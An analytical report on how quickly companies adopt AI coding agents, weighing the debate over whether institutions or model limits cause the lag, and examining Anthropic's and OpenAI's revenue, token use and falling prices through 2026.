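Newer and less senior staff at Microsoft were more likely to adopt Copilot, and the evidence suggests they gained more from it. By the end of the data period, 82% of developers with below-median tenure had used it, compared with 72% of the rest.

Agents may instead help experienced developers more. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied organisations that used Cursor's agent. According to a summary by Plushcap, these organisations merged 39% more pull requests after the agent's introduction. Developers accepted the agent's code about 6% more often for each additional standard deviation of experience. This may be because experienced developers can quickly judge whether the code is right.

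LeadDev reports that nearly two thirds of first messages to the agent asked it to write code, but experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan or an explanation. Planning first probably leads to fewer rejected changes. An agent may return changes to 20 files, which are harder for a junior developer to check than a line or two of autocomplete.

Sarkar's 39% is also useful because it is based on merged pull requests, whereas Demirer and colleagues count all those that developers open. The two counts can differ considerably. In Cursor's own figures for its cloud agents in June 2026, the share of pull requests that merge falls from 67% to 59% as the number per conversation rises. At 59%, developers have to open about 14% more pull requests than at 67% to merge the same number.

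### Slow take-up and slow delivery

In the experiments at Microsoft and Accenture, people had the tool but many ignored it for months, so the lag was mostly slow take-up. In the GitHub study, commits rose almost at once after take-up, but releases rose slowly and much less. For professional developers in 2026, this gap between commits and releases is probably a larger problem than slow take-up.

Suppose 80% of a company's developers use agents, close to the share the surveys suggest, and each gets the average gains from interactive agents. The company's commits are then up by 87% and its releases by 16%. If the remaining 20% of developers start using agents and gain just as much, the increase in releases goes from 16% to 20%. If instead the existing users raise their release growth to half their commit growth, it goes from 16% to 44%.

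Companies don't necessarily want releases to keep pace with code. Users may prefer one good update a month to four hurried ones, and some of the extra commits are experiments that nobody meant to ship. But the comparison between code and releases would have to be very wrong for the remaining developers who haven't adopted AI to matter more than testing and review. In other occupations, where far fewer people use AI regularly, slow adoption probably still matters a lot, and there is no equally detailed record of what happens after people adopt it.

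Some of the missing releases may just be late. In the GitHub study, releases rose gradually after adoption, as one would expect if software takes months to finish. In the complementarity model, however, most of the extra code never becomes finished software if human work stays fixed. Following the same developers for two or three years would help settle whether the missing releases eventually appear.

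Slow delivery can also slow adoption. A developer may see her commits double and want to keep the agent, while her manager may see releases rise by 20% or less and wonder whether to pay for more.

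## Reports from firms and the dispute over what causes the lag

Companies attribute their limited use of coding agents to lawyers, security reviews, old code, budgets and a shortage of people to check the results. Dwarkesh Patel, an essayist and podcast host, thinks these explanations are mostly excuses for models that can't yet do the work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the obstacles are real but that companies get past them in months or a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect full adoption to take decades, however good the models become.

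### What companies say slows them

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) explains that before a large company adopts a coding tool, its legal, security and procurement teams have to vet the vendor, check that the tool protects the company's code and its customers' data, and negotiate a price. Scheduled contract reviews already bring these teams together, so they are the easiest time to add a product. Companies' changes to their main GitHub licences cluster around the dates of these reviews. If a company reviews its contract every January and a new agent comes out in February, the agent may wait 11 months even if every developer wants it.

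Approval is harder still when a mistake could hurt someone. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) reports on firms that write the software inside physical products. One engineer said they need to certify agents but don't know how when the models keep changing. Suppose certification takes six months and a new model comes out every two. By the time the firm approves a model, three newer ones exist, and if AI companies release models faster, the firm falls further behind. Another participant said developers hesitated to try AI because it made them look less productive.

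Even an approved agent may lack the company-specific information it needs. Dhanyamraju and Raghav (2026), in *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents*, describe this problem at SAP, the business software company where they work. Public training data and official documents often leave out in-house programming languages, local conventions, recent fixes and unwritten habits. If one team's agent spends an hour finding out why a billing test fails every Monday, the next team's agent may have to repeat the work. SAP has built a shared memory that collects such lessons with the contributor's approval and turns them into questions and answers. It screens them for obvious security and privacy risks and supplies them to later agents. In July 2026 SAP was still evaluating whether this improved the agents' work.

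Some companies have removed most of these obstacles and run into a different one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a case study of a software company that set its engineers a "2×" target. The company gave them commercial coding tools with no seat or token limits and encouraged them to experiment, but, as the title suggests, human review couldn't keep up. The researchers treat the effects they found as an upper bound for the industry because conditions at the company were favourable. Even there, developers had to adjust to Cursor, then to Claude Code from July 2025, and then to working without Cursor from February 2026.

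Many engineers elsewhere haven't got that far, according to Kilo's *The AI Coding Revolution Hasn't Started Yet* (2026). Engineers at a conference in Minneapolis told a Kilo employee that they couldn't get approval, didn't know where to start, or had tried Copilot's autocomplete and found it unimpressive. Some said their teams didn't believe agents worked. Kilo concludes that most engineers haven't adopted AI coding tools, which conflicts with every large survey. Conversations at one conference can't show what share of engineers use the tools, and Kilo sells a coding agent, so it benefits if readers think they can still get ahead of everyone else. But the reasons the engineers gave are believable. Disappointment with an older tool is the kind of outdated evidence that slows adoption in Young's model of social learning.

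*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) draws a similar list of barriers from earlier studies and observes that those studies provide less evidence on how the barriers interact. For example, a bank might spend six months on a security review and then discover that the agent can't follow its 30-year-old payment system. Its managers would blame the lawyers at first and the code later, but removing only one of these obstacles would have achieved little.

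### Two rollouts, at Uber and Microsoft

At Uber, monthly AI use became nearly universal among engineers within about 14 months of Claude Code's preview in February 2025. The company encouraged engineers to use such tools as much as possible and ranked them on leaderboards by how much they used them, according to Fortune (2026). By April 2026 about 95% of them used AI tools every month, Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026) reports, though that figure may include people who used only autocomplete or a chatbot.

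Uber's managers hadn't expected use to grow so fast. That April its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told Bratton that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year (*Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*, 2026). In May its operating chief, Macdonald, questioned whether the spending was worthwhile, saying it was harder to justify if Uber couldn't "draw a direct line" from tokens to useful features (Quartz, 2026).

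By mid-2026 Uber had capped each employee's spending on AI coding tools at $1,500 a month, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* (2026). That is about what the top 5% of Claude Code users on Anthropic's enterprise plan spend, so most engineers would not reach it. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reported in August that costs had fallen while use kept growing. Budgets seem to have changed how Uber's engineers used agents more than whether they used them.

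Reports on Uber also show how hard it is to compare companies' figures. In April, AI generated nearly 70% of the code Uber's engineers committed, according to Tech Newsday, while Outlook Business puts the agents' share at around 10%. The lower figure probably counts only changes that an agent wrote alone. Uber's in-house agent was making about 1,800 of those a week. If they were 10% of the total, Uber was making about 18,000 changes a week, and people had some part in the other 90%.

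Microsoft's rollout shows more clearly how use spreads between engineers. Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in its public projects as early as January 2025, earlier than in those of almost any other large organisation. But the rollout of terminal agents studied in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) didn't come until early 2026, even though Microsoft owns GitHub and sells one of the two tools.

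Three Microsoft researchers followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers. First use of AI coding tools spread mainly through social networks. Whether engineers kept using the tools depended more on how much they coded than on who they were. Adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted throughout the four-month study.

These engineers had the same employer and access to the same models, so neither a slow legal department nor a weak model can easily explain why some started later than others. Seeing a colleague use the tool apparently helped engineers start, but colleagues also tend to do similar work, so some may have started together because the tool suited their projects.

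Neither rollout can show what would have happened under different conditions, such as at Uber without the leaderboards. Companies that try agents and quietly give up are also less likely to talk to reporters. Executives, too, often tailor what they say to an audience. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder credited AI with enabling smaller teams. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites reporting that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. It also cites a survey in which 59% of American hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than a shortage of money. Similarly, a manager who doubts that agents are worth the price may find it easier to cite security concerns instead.

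### Patel's case that the models fall short

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that companies hire people all the time, even though employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad choice is expensive. An AI worker as capable as a person would be much easier to hire, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its other copies. A company that was happy with one copy could also start a thousand more.

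Patel argues that if such workers existed, companies would take them on faster than they hire people. Companies haven't done this outside coding, so he concludes that the models lack something important. He calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", meaning a comforting excuse.

Patel thinks models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just resembles one. An AI company could train a model for that task, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has a hundred other small tasks that change from day to day. A person learns these from a few corrections. In a February 2026 interview with Amodei, published as *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*, Patel gave an example from his own work. Models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing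 clips from a transcript, but he can't coach them to improve as he could an employee, so he still hires people.

Patel's business is presumably too small to need a procurement department, and he has spent years building AI tools for himself. He still prefers a human even though he doesn't face most of the obstacles that large companies complain about, which makes his example better evidence than it may appear. But it is only one business, and the models have improved since February.

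Patel's argument best supports the claim that current models aren't equivalent to human employees, and Amodei agreed with him about that. But it doesn't show that people already use the abilities these models do have. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, gave a counterexample in September 2025. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one from the menu on any given day. Use of these models rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically.

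The comparison with hiring has a weak premise too. Patel assumes that once a company has vetted a model, it can trust every copy. But AI companies replace their models several times a year, which is what troubled the engineer who had to certify them. A flaw in a model also affects the work of every copy, not just the work of one employee. Employers also have contracts, references, supervisors and courts to help them deal with people. A longer review may therefore be reasonable for an agent with access to all of a company's files.

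He also points out that AI companies' revenue is about four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. Revenue is a poor measure of how much capability is missing, however, because AI work is cheap. If an agent does for $10 what a freelancer does for $200, replacing every such freelancer would bring AI companies only a twentieth of the freelancers' pay.

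Patel's commercial interests are less obvious than those of an AI company's head, but the interview page advertises three sponsors. One of them, Labelbox, sells AI companies the kind of specialised training tasks that he considers a symptom of the models' inability to learn, so his argument is, if anything, awkward for that sponsor.

### Amodei's two exponentials

Amodei told Patel that models' capability is growing exponentially, and that their spread through the economy is also growing exponentially but lags behind. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

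His main evidence is a comparison between customers. Any developer can set up Claude Code easily, yet individual developers and young start-ups adopt such products many months before, in his example, a large company that sells food. The large company has to get the product through legal, security and compliance checks. Its leaders have to understand why they should spend, say, $50 million, then convince managers two levels down and plan a rollout to 3,000 developers. Someone may also have to change permissions or notice that an old program that checks code before release needs rewriting, though an agent can do the rewriting.

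On Cheeky Pint in mid-2025, Amodei said that a start-up gives large companies a reason to hurry when it shows what is possible and becomes a threat. He recommended that large companies set up a small, separate team to build prototypes before taking on the harder work of integrating them.

The comparison is persuasive because every firm gets the same product, but the product may be more useful to some firms than to others. A start-up's code is new and small, while the food company may have 20 years of code in languages that are rare in models' training data. If Claude Code works well on the start-up's code and badly on the food company's, that company's delay is partly due to the tool's lack of capability, as Patel would argue.

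Amodei also said that many large companies find Claude Code so productive that they take shortcuts in their usual procurement process. If so, the length of the delay depends partly on the quality of the model. Suppose approving an agent costs a company $200,000 in staff time, and the agent is worth $50 a month to each of its 100 developers after running costs. The company gains $60,000 a year and needs more than three years to recover the cost of approval, so it has little reason to hurry. If a better model is worth $300 a month to each developer, the company gains $360,000 a year and recovers the cost in under seven months. Either a cheaper review or a better model can bring the decision forward, so it makes little sense to attribute the lag to only one of them.

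Amodei's position is also hard to refute because his timeline is so broad. He told Patel that after AI reaches the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center", trillions of dollars in revenue might follow in one year, two years or, though he was sceptical of this, five. He has a commercial interest in this position, because Anthropic can expect customers' money later if only paperwork is slowing them down, but has to build something better first if the models fall short.

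His own company provides some of the best evidence that paperwork doesn't explain the whole lag. In February he guessed that coding models were speeding up work at Anthropic by 15 to 20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Anthropic doesn't have to buy Claude Code from anyone, and its engineers know the tool better than any customer does, so slow diffusion can't explain why the gain there was still so modest.

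### Narayanan and Kapoor on why institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish improvements in AI methods from the products built on them, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. That process took decades for past technologies such as electricity. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that this change in how people work hadn't really started even in software engineering.

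They expect the slowest change where errors have serious consequences. Hospitals, courts and insurers use many tools that predict what will happen to a person, and most of these still rely on decades-old statistical methods, because people can understand and test simple models. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic showed the danger of using models that are harder to understand and test. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which comes too late to help.

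The two describe software work as a sandwich in which people decide what to build, then build it, then deliver something they can answer for. Agents shorten the middle step. In his talk, Narayanan put that step at perhaps a third of the work, which limits the gain from faster coding. If coding becomes ten times faster and nothing else changes, a job that took 30 days takes 21, and the team can finish 43% more. If coding becomes instantaneous, the job takes 20 days and the gain is 50%, only seven percentage points higher.

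The argument depends on the other 20 days staying fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor place testing, integration and maintenance in the delivery layer, and agents already run tests and fix what fails. If agents cut the 20 days by a quarter as well, the job takes 15 days and output doubles. Nobody has shown that the outer layers can't shrink. Human understanding and accountability may well limit how far they shrink, but part of that limit is a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that societies use norms and law to keep people accountable, so their forecast is partly a statement of what they would like to happen.

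They are also inconsistent about the role of capability. Their September 2025 guide says better models won't overcome the barriers to diffusion, and their June 2026 essay adds that AI's limitations aren't the reason deciding and delivering have resisted it. But the same essay warns that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship critical code they haven't fully tested and understood.

In his talk, Narayanan compared two agents that both score 70% on a benchmark. One always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, so it is useful because a company can give it those tasks. The other might fail at any task 30% of the time, which makes it much harder to use. His team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He suggested that people who have little success with AI may know something about its limits that the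 industry doesn't. That is close to Patel's view, and it implies that more reliable models would spread faster.

The jump in use of ChatGPT's thinking models is another difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor. People hadn't changed their habits in a year, but OpenAI got round them with one change to the product. Not every habit is so easy to design around. Changing a product's settings can't reorganise a hospital, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor don't sell AI, but they publish a newsletter and are writing a book about their theory, so they too have something to lose if it fails.

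### Predictions that could separate them

None of them has set out a complete list of forecasts, but their arguments imply different answers to the same questions.

| Question | Patel | Amodei | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does use jump when a better model appears? | Yes, if it can do jobs that earlier models couldn't | Yes, first among individuals and start-ups, then in large firms months later | More people may try it, but organisations change little for years |
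| Do new firms without old processes adopt at once? | They use it as a tool but still hire people | Yes, almost at once | Often, but not where errors are costly |
| Does the lag shrink with each release? | It nearly disappears once models learn on the job | It gets shorter but never reaches zero | The time needed to reorganise work barely changes |

A good model did appear in November 2025. *November Inflection*, on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, collects accounts from developers who date a change in their work to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and its competitors. Robbes and colleagues also found that several organisations took up agents faster around the turn of the year. But the Christmas holidays gave busy people a couple of weeks to experiment, so free time may have contributed. The holidays can't have been the whole cause, because use of Claude Code among developers more than doubled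 between JetBrains' January survey and the summer.

The jump fits Amodei's view and Patel's argument, though Patel never applied his to coding. It is also compatible with the views of Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that programmers adopt tools quickly. They wrote in September 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their views. A release alone therefore can't count against those views, but evidence that companies were shipping much more finished software soon after one would.

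Public code offers a better test of the role of old processes. The GitHub data showed that new projects use agents far more often than old ones, even within the same organisations. Projects at one company usually share lawyers and a purchasing department, so company-wide approval can't easily explain the gap. Something about the older projects must explain it, such as unwritten knowledge that a model can't learn or routines that maintainers don't want to change. The first reason would support Patel's view and the second would support Narayanan and Kapoor's, but counting files doesn't show which reason applies.

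Robbes and colleagues report that some organisations, such as ioBroker, changed their projects almost overnight, while Pulumi adopted agents in waves. An overnight change could mean that one person added the same instruction file to every project, so it is better evidence of a quick decision than of a quick change in how people work.

It is hard to measure whether the lag is shrinking, because later releases will spread faster than the first under all three theories. Once a company has approved Claude Code, a new model can reach its developers through the same product and contract. A fair comparison would use products that each need a new approval, and count the months until the same share of large firms uses each one weekly.

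Researchers can use contract dates to isolate the effect of paperwork. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* examines when each company's first scheduled review fell after GitHub launched Copilot for businesses in 2023. If the reviews followed a fixed calendar, their timing had nothing to do with how good Copilot was. If companies with early reviews adopted it much sooner than similar companies with late ones, the difference would be due entirely to administrative delay, which Patel's theory leaves out.

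Models that learn on the job would provide the most direct test of Patel's theory. In December 2025 he thought it might take another 5 to 10 years for models to learn continually at a human level. In February 2026 Amodei gave roughly even odds that within one to three years Patel would be as happy with an AI video editor as with a human who had worked for him for six months. If such an editor exists by early 2029 and offices still take years to adopt similar systems, Patel will have been wrong about what causes the lag. He will also have been wrong if agents take over much of office work without learning on the job.

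SAP could get an answer much sooner, on a smaller scale, by giving its shared memory to some teams but not others and keeping the model and rules the same. Any difference in how much work the teams handed to agents would show how far missing knowledge had been holding them back.

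## Token use and revenue: what slow spread predicts and what the accounts show

Slow uptake limits what AI companies earn, whether the cause is lawyers, old code or weak models. For a company that charges by the token,

revenue = potential users × share adopting × tokens per adopter × effective price per token.

The table shows one year in an invented market, using adoption shares from the second and third years of the earlier Bass example.

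| | Before | A year later | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential users | 100 million | 100 million | 1 |
| Share adopting | 15% | 33% | 2.2 |
| Tokens per adopter per month | 10 million | 40 million | 4 |
| Price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.60 | 0.6 |
| Revenue per month | $150 million | $792 million | 5.3 |

Adoption alone would have multiplied revenue by 2.2. Heavier use raises that multiple to 8.8, and cheaper tokens reduce it to 5.3. In the next year of the Bass example, adoption goes from 33% to 57%. If use per person doubles and the price falls by another 40%, revenue grows only 2.1 times. The number of users and the amount each one uses are both still rising fast, but an investor might see trouble in the drop from 5.3 to 2.1.

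Late adopters can lower the average number of tokens used per adopter. Suppose the first 5 of 100 potential adopters use 20 units each, or 100 in total, and the other 95 join later.

| Each later adopter spends | Total spending | Multiple of the first group's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 195 | 1.95 |
| 5 units | 575 | 5.75 |
| 20 units | 2,000 | 20 |

The number of users rises twentyfold in every row, but revenue less than doubles in the first. A forecaster who multiplies what each early user spends by the number of people yet to start is predicting the last row. Nobody has yet followed the same users for long enough to know which row is closest to what will happen.

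The formula fits Anthropic fairly well. Sacra reports that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges and 21% from subscriptions. The formula fits OpenAI's consumer business less well, because fifty million subscribers paying $20 a month bring in $12 billion a year no matter how many tokens they use.

### What slow diffusion implies

If adoption lags capability, revenue should keep growing for a while after models stop improving, because people who could already benefit are still signing up. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then freezes, AI will still eventually be a trillion-dollar industry. The two companies had roughly 60% of the generative AI market in mid-2026. At that share, $300 billion for them would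 mean about $500 billion for the industry, which would then only have to double.

Slow diffusion also means today's revenue understates what today's models can do. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that in the third quarter those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it. At that rate, a company with expenses of $10 billion a year would pay Anthropic less than $10 million.

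That leaves plenty of room for growth, but perhaps less than a thousandfold gap suggests, because AI work is cheap. If an agent costs a twentieth as much as people do, a company that replaces human work worth 1% of its expenses will spend only 0.05% of those expenses on the agent. The low share also fits Patel's view that the models can't yet do most of the work.

Slow spread also implies that early revenue depends on a few heavy buyers, as Anthropic's spending records showed. Decisions at a handful of companies can then speed up or stall revenue growth, even while thousands of others steadily adopt coding agents.

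### Two fast-growing companies

OpenAI and Anthropic usually publicise run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. When revenue is growing quickly, the run-rate is much higher than the revenue in the accounts. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run-rate of $9 billion, but it took in $4.6 billion during the year.

You and Bye put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run-rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. OpenAI's run-rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

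When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic books everything they pay as revenue, while OpenAI books only what the platform passes on. About half of Anthropic's revenue comes through such platforms, so if the platforms kept a quarter of each sale, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's total by about 12%. The difference matters more for comparing the companies' revenue than for comparing their growth rates.

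Anthropic's share prospectus lists annual revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The table combines Rijo's figures with those in the amended prospectus, as summarised by Sacra. Quarterly figures that neither source lists are calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue, $ billion | Multiple of the quarter before |
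|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 2.1 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 1.8 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 1.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 2.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 2.4 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 1.5 |

Growth slowed through 2025, more than recovered in early 2026 and slowed again in the summer. In a Bass model with an unchanging product, the growth multiple can only fall, so something must have changed around the new year. The obvious candidate is Opus 4.5, released in late November. Growth peaked between April and June, more than four months after that release. Such a delay would be expected if companies took time to respond to a better model, though Anthropic also released other models in the meantime.

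You and Bye describe such growth as a series of stacked S-curves, one for each threshold that models cross. They point out that OpenAI made about $28 million in 2022 and reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Its growth then slowed, with revenue tripling in 2024. On this view, growth from coding agents could slow just as quickly unless models cross another threshold, such as handling large projects or office work.

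The accounts can't yet show whether revenue would grow after a stall in capability, because capability hasn't stalled. The closest thing to a stall was in the later quarters of 2025. Revenue grew by about half between the third quarter and the fourth, before most of the effect of Opus 4.5 could have appeared. But Anthropic released several smaller upgrades that year, so this growth didn't come from diffusion alone.

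### Old customers and new ones

Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% covers only businesses that were already customers a year earlier, and it counts those that have since left as paying nothing. If ten firms paid a total of $100 last year, and one has left while the other nine now pay a total of $900, net revenue retention is 900%.

At 900%, the $1.38 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 would grow to roughly $12.4 billion. Actual revenue a year later was $16.96 billion, so customers who had joined since then would account for the other $4.5 billion, or 27% of the total. By this estimate, existing customers multiplied revenue by 9 and new ones by a further 1.4.

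The true share from existing customers is probably lower, because the 900% figure excludes individual subscribers. If businesses supplied 80% of the earlier revenue, their spending would have grown from $1.1 billion to about $10 billion, or 59% of the later total. On either estimate, most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from businesses that were already paying it a year earlier.

Spending per customer can rise because more staff use agents, as well as because each person uses them more. A business would spend nine times as much if it gave agents to five times as many staff and each used 1.8 times as much. In a company of 10,000 people, most of the spread happens after the company becomes a customer. Anthropic would have to publish active users per customer to show whether adoption or intensity of use contributed more.

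### How much revenue depends on new models

Azeem Azhar, founder of the research newsletter Exponential View, estimates that more than 80% of revenue comes from models six months old or less. This seems to contradict the idea that revenue could keep growing even if models stopped improving.

However, customers who would have paid anyway also move to the newest model. If an office spends $1,000 a month on one model in January and the same amount on its successor in July, all the July revenue from that office comes from a new model, but the revenue hasn't grown. If customers switch within two months, as OpenRouter's paying customers did, any company that releases a model every few months will earn almost all its revenue from recent models.

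Fast growth has a similar effect. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.6 times what it had been two quarters earlier, so 72% of it had been added in those six months. Even if all existing customers had kept spending the same amount on old models, and only the additional spending had gone to new models, the new models would have accounted for 72% of revenue.

Azhar's figure does show that a company can't safely stop improving while its rivals continue. Sacra reports that businesses often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases come out. Many customers could leave within weeks if Anthropic alone stalled, but if every company stalled, they would have nowhere better to go, and most would presumably keep paying for what they had. Forecasts that rely on diffusion are therefore safer for the industry as a whole than for any one company.

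### OpenAI's growth and Google's tokens

OpenAI's revenue grew by 253% in 2025, according to *We Are All Junior Talent Now* by Tunguz, a venture capitalist who follows the AI companies' accounts on his blog, and it roughly tripled in the year to August 2026. Growth had lately been faster among businesses. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in September that enterprise revenue had risen 32% between June and July. At that rate, enterprise revenue would grow 28-fold in a year, so a single good month is a poor guide to annual growth. Roytburg adds that the growth seems to have come from a larger market share, so some of it was probably business that Anthropic lost.

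Google publishes token counts for all its products. *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?* (Tunguz, 2025) collects three of them, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the fourth as a rate of 1.2 billion tokens a second.

| Reported | Tokens per month | Average monthly growth since the figure before |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | 43% |
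| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | 10% |
| May 2026 | about 3,100 trillion | 13% |

In October 2025 Tunguz asked whether growth was slowing. He suggested that Google might be limiting free users, running short of data centres or getting the same results from fewer tokens. Growth then continued at a slower but still rapid pace. The token count in May 2026 was about 6.5 times that of a year earlier, somewhat less than the roughly tenfold yearly growth Epoch AI gives for Google.

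These counts are a poor measure of adoption. Google puts AI summaries in its search results, so a person who has never chosen to use AI can generate thousands of tokens by looking up a recipe, and she pays nothing for them. If Google makes the summaries longer, token use rises without new adopters or revenue.

Exponential View estimates industry-wide token use at about 40 quadrillion a quarter, a figure Epoch AI cites, and industry revenue at an annual rate of around $175 billion in June 2026. Dividing annual revenue by annual token use gives about $1.10 per million tokens. That is close to what American businesses were paying in the spring, though the average mixes free search summaries with expensive coding sessions.

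### Cheaper tokens and tighter budgets

The effective price that Ramp's customers pay fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents by September, a drop of 41%. At the lower price, sellers' revenue stays the same only if customers use 69% more tokens.

Some of the drop comes from price cuts. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and Anthropic announced cuts in August. Customers also chose cheaper models. Roytburg reports that the share of usage going to frontier models, the most capable ones, fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Fable 5.1 cost $50 per million output tokens and Sonnet 5.5 costs $10, so moving a job from Fable to Sonnet cuts its cost by 80% if it takes the same number of tokens.

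That shift can't explain the whole fall in prices. Even if all the other models were free, going from 53% to 45% would lower the average price by only 15%, but from 1 August to early September OpenAI's effective price fell by 38% and Anthropic's by 22%. Price cuts probably explain much of the rest. Longer agent sessions may also contribute if Ramp's token counts include stored text that models reread, which is billed at a steep discount.

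Better models can also make a job cheaper even if the price per token doesn't fall. According to Anthropic's prospectus, which Rijo quotes, Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. Friar would like OpenAI to stop counting tokens and charge businesses only for completed work. If that becomes common, forecasters will learn very little from a falling price per token.

Ramp's top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, but if they paid average prices, they must have used more tokens. Spending 10% less buys 15% more tokens if prices are 22% lower, and 45% more if prices are 38% lower. That is good for these firms, but it leaves sellers with less revenue from them to pay for data centres.

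Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, calls the falling price a "crack in the AI thesis". By contrast, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that produce tokens, said in the spring that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. The top 1% of spenders in Ramp's data spend about a third of that amount per employee.

A backlash against AI spending had begun by early summer. Amazon and Meta shut down their token leaderboards in May. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned that Anthropic was especially exposed because it earns more from businesses than from consumers. Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, but it sells a competing agent, so its decision is weak evidence that the tokens were wasted.

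It is hard to say how much of the spring's use was waste. If a tenth of a company's tokens come from staff trying to climb a leaderboard, cutting them lowers Anthropic's revenue from that company by a tenth, but the company loses no useful work. Growth would then look weaker than the underlying demand. But those tokens also inflated the earlier growth and the heavy users' averages, so anyone who used the spring's heaviest spenders to predict how much later adopters will use started from too high a figure. Kharazian now hears of companies whose default settings steer staff away from frontier models, which suggests that these companies expect most work can be done without them.

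### Why Anthropic slowed in the summer

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Growth probably slowed more sharply than these quarterly figures suggest. Revenue averaged $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter. The annual run-rate of $65 billion at the end of July works out to about $5.4 billion a month, 41% above that average. If July's revenue was at that level, the third quarter's total implies an average of about $5.8 billion for August and September, only 6% more than July.

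Sacra estimates a run-rate of $80 billion for the end of October, or about $6.7 billion a month, so growth seems to have picked up again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had expected this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). These monthly figures are based on press reports and an outside estimate, and small errors in them would change the pattern.

Lower prices directly explain little of the slowdown. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that price reductions on new model versions and contract discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same use, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. The estimate doesn't seem to include revenue lost when customers moved to a cheaper existing model, so the full effect of cheaper tokens was probably larger.

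Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, when many people are on holiday. Anthropic's 2025 figures don't support this. Its revenue grew 1.8-fold that summer, faster than in the autumn.

There is more evidence for saturation among the largest buyers. The five largest customers' share of revenue fell from about 29% in the first half of the year to 21% in the third quarter. If their share was the same in each of the first two quarters, their spending rose only about 6% from the second quarter to the third, while everyone else's rose 64%. But even if the top five had kept pace, total growth would have been 64%, far below 144%, so growth in other customers' spending slowed too.

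Spending by the largest buyers may also have levelled off because they found alternatives. Cursor, for instance, built its Composer 2.5 model on an open Chinese model. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. The accounts don't show whether a customer's spending levelled off because it had found enough uses for Claude or because it had found another supplier.

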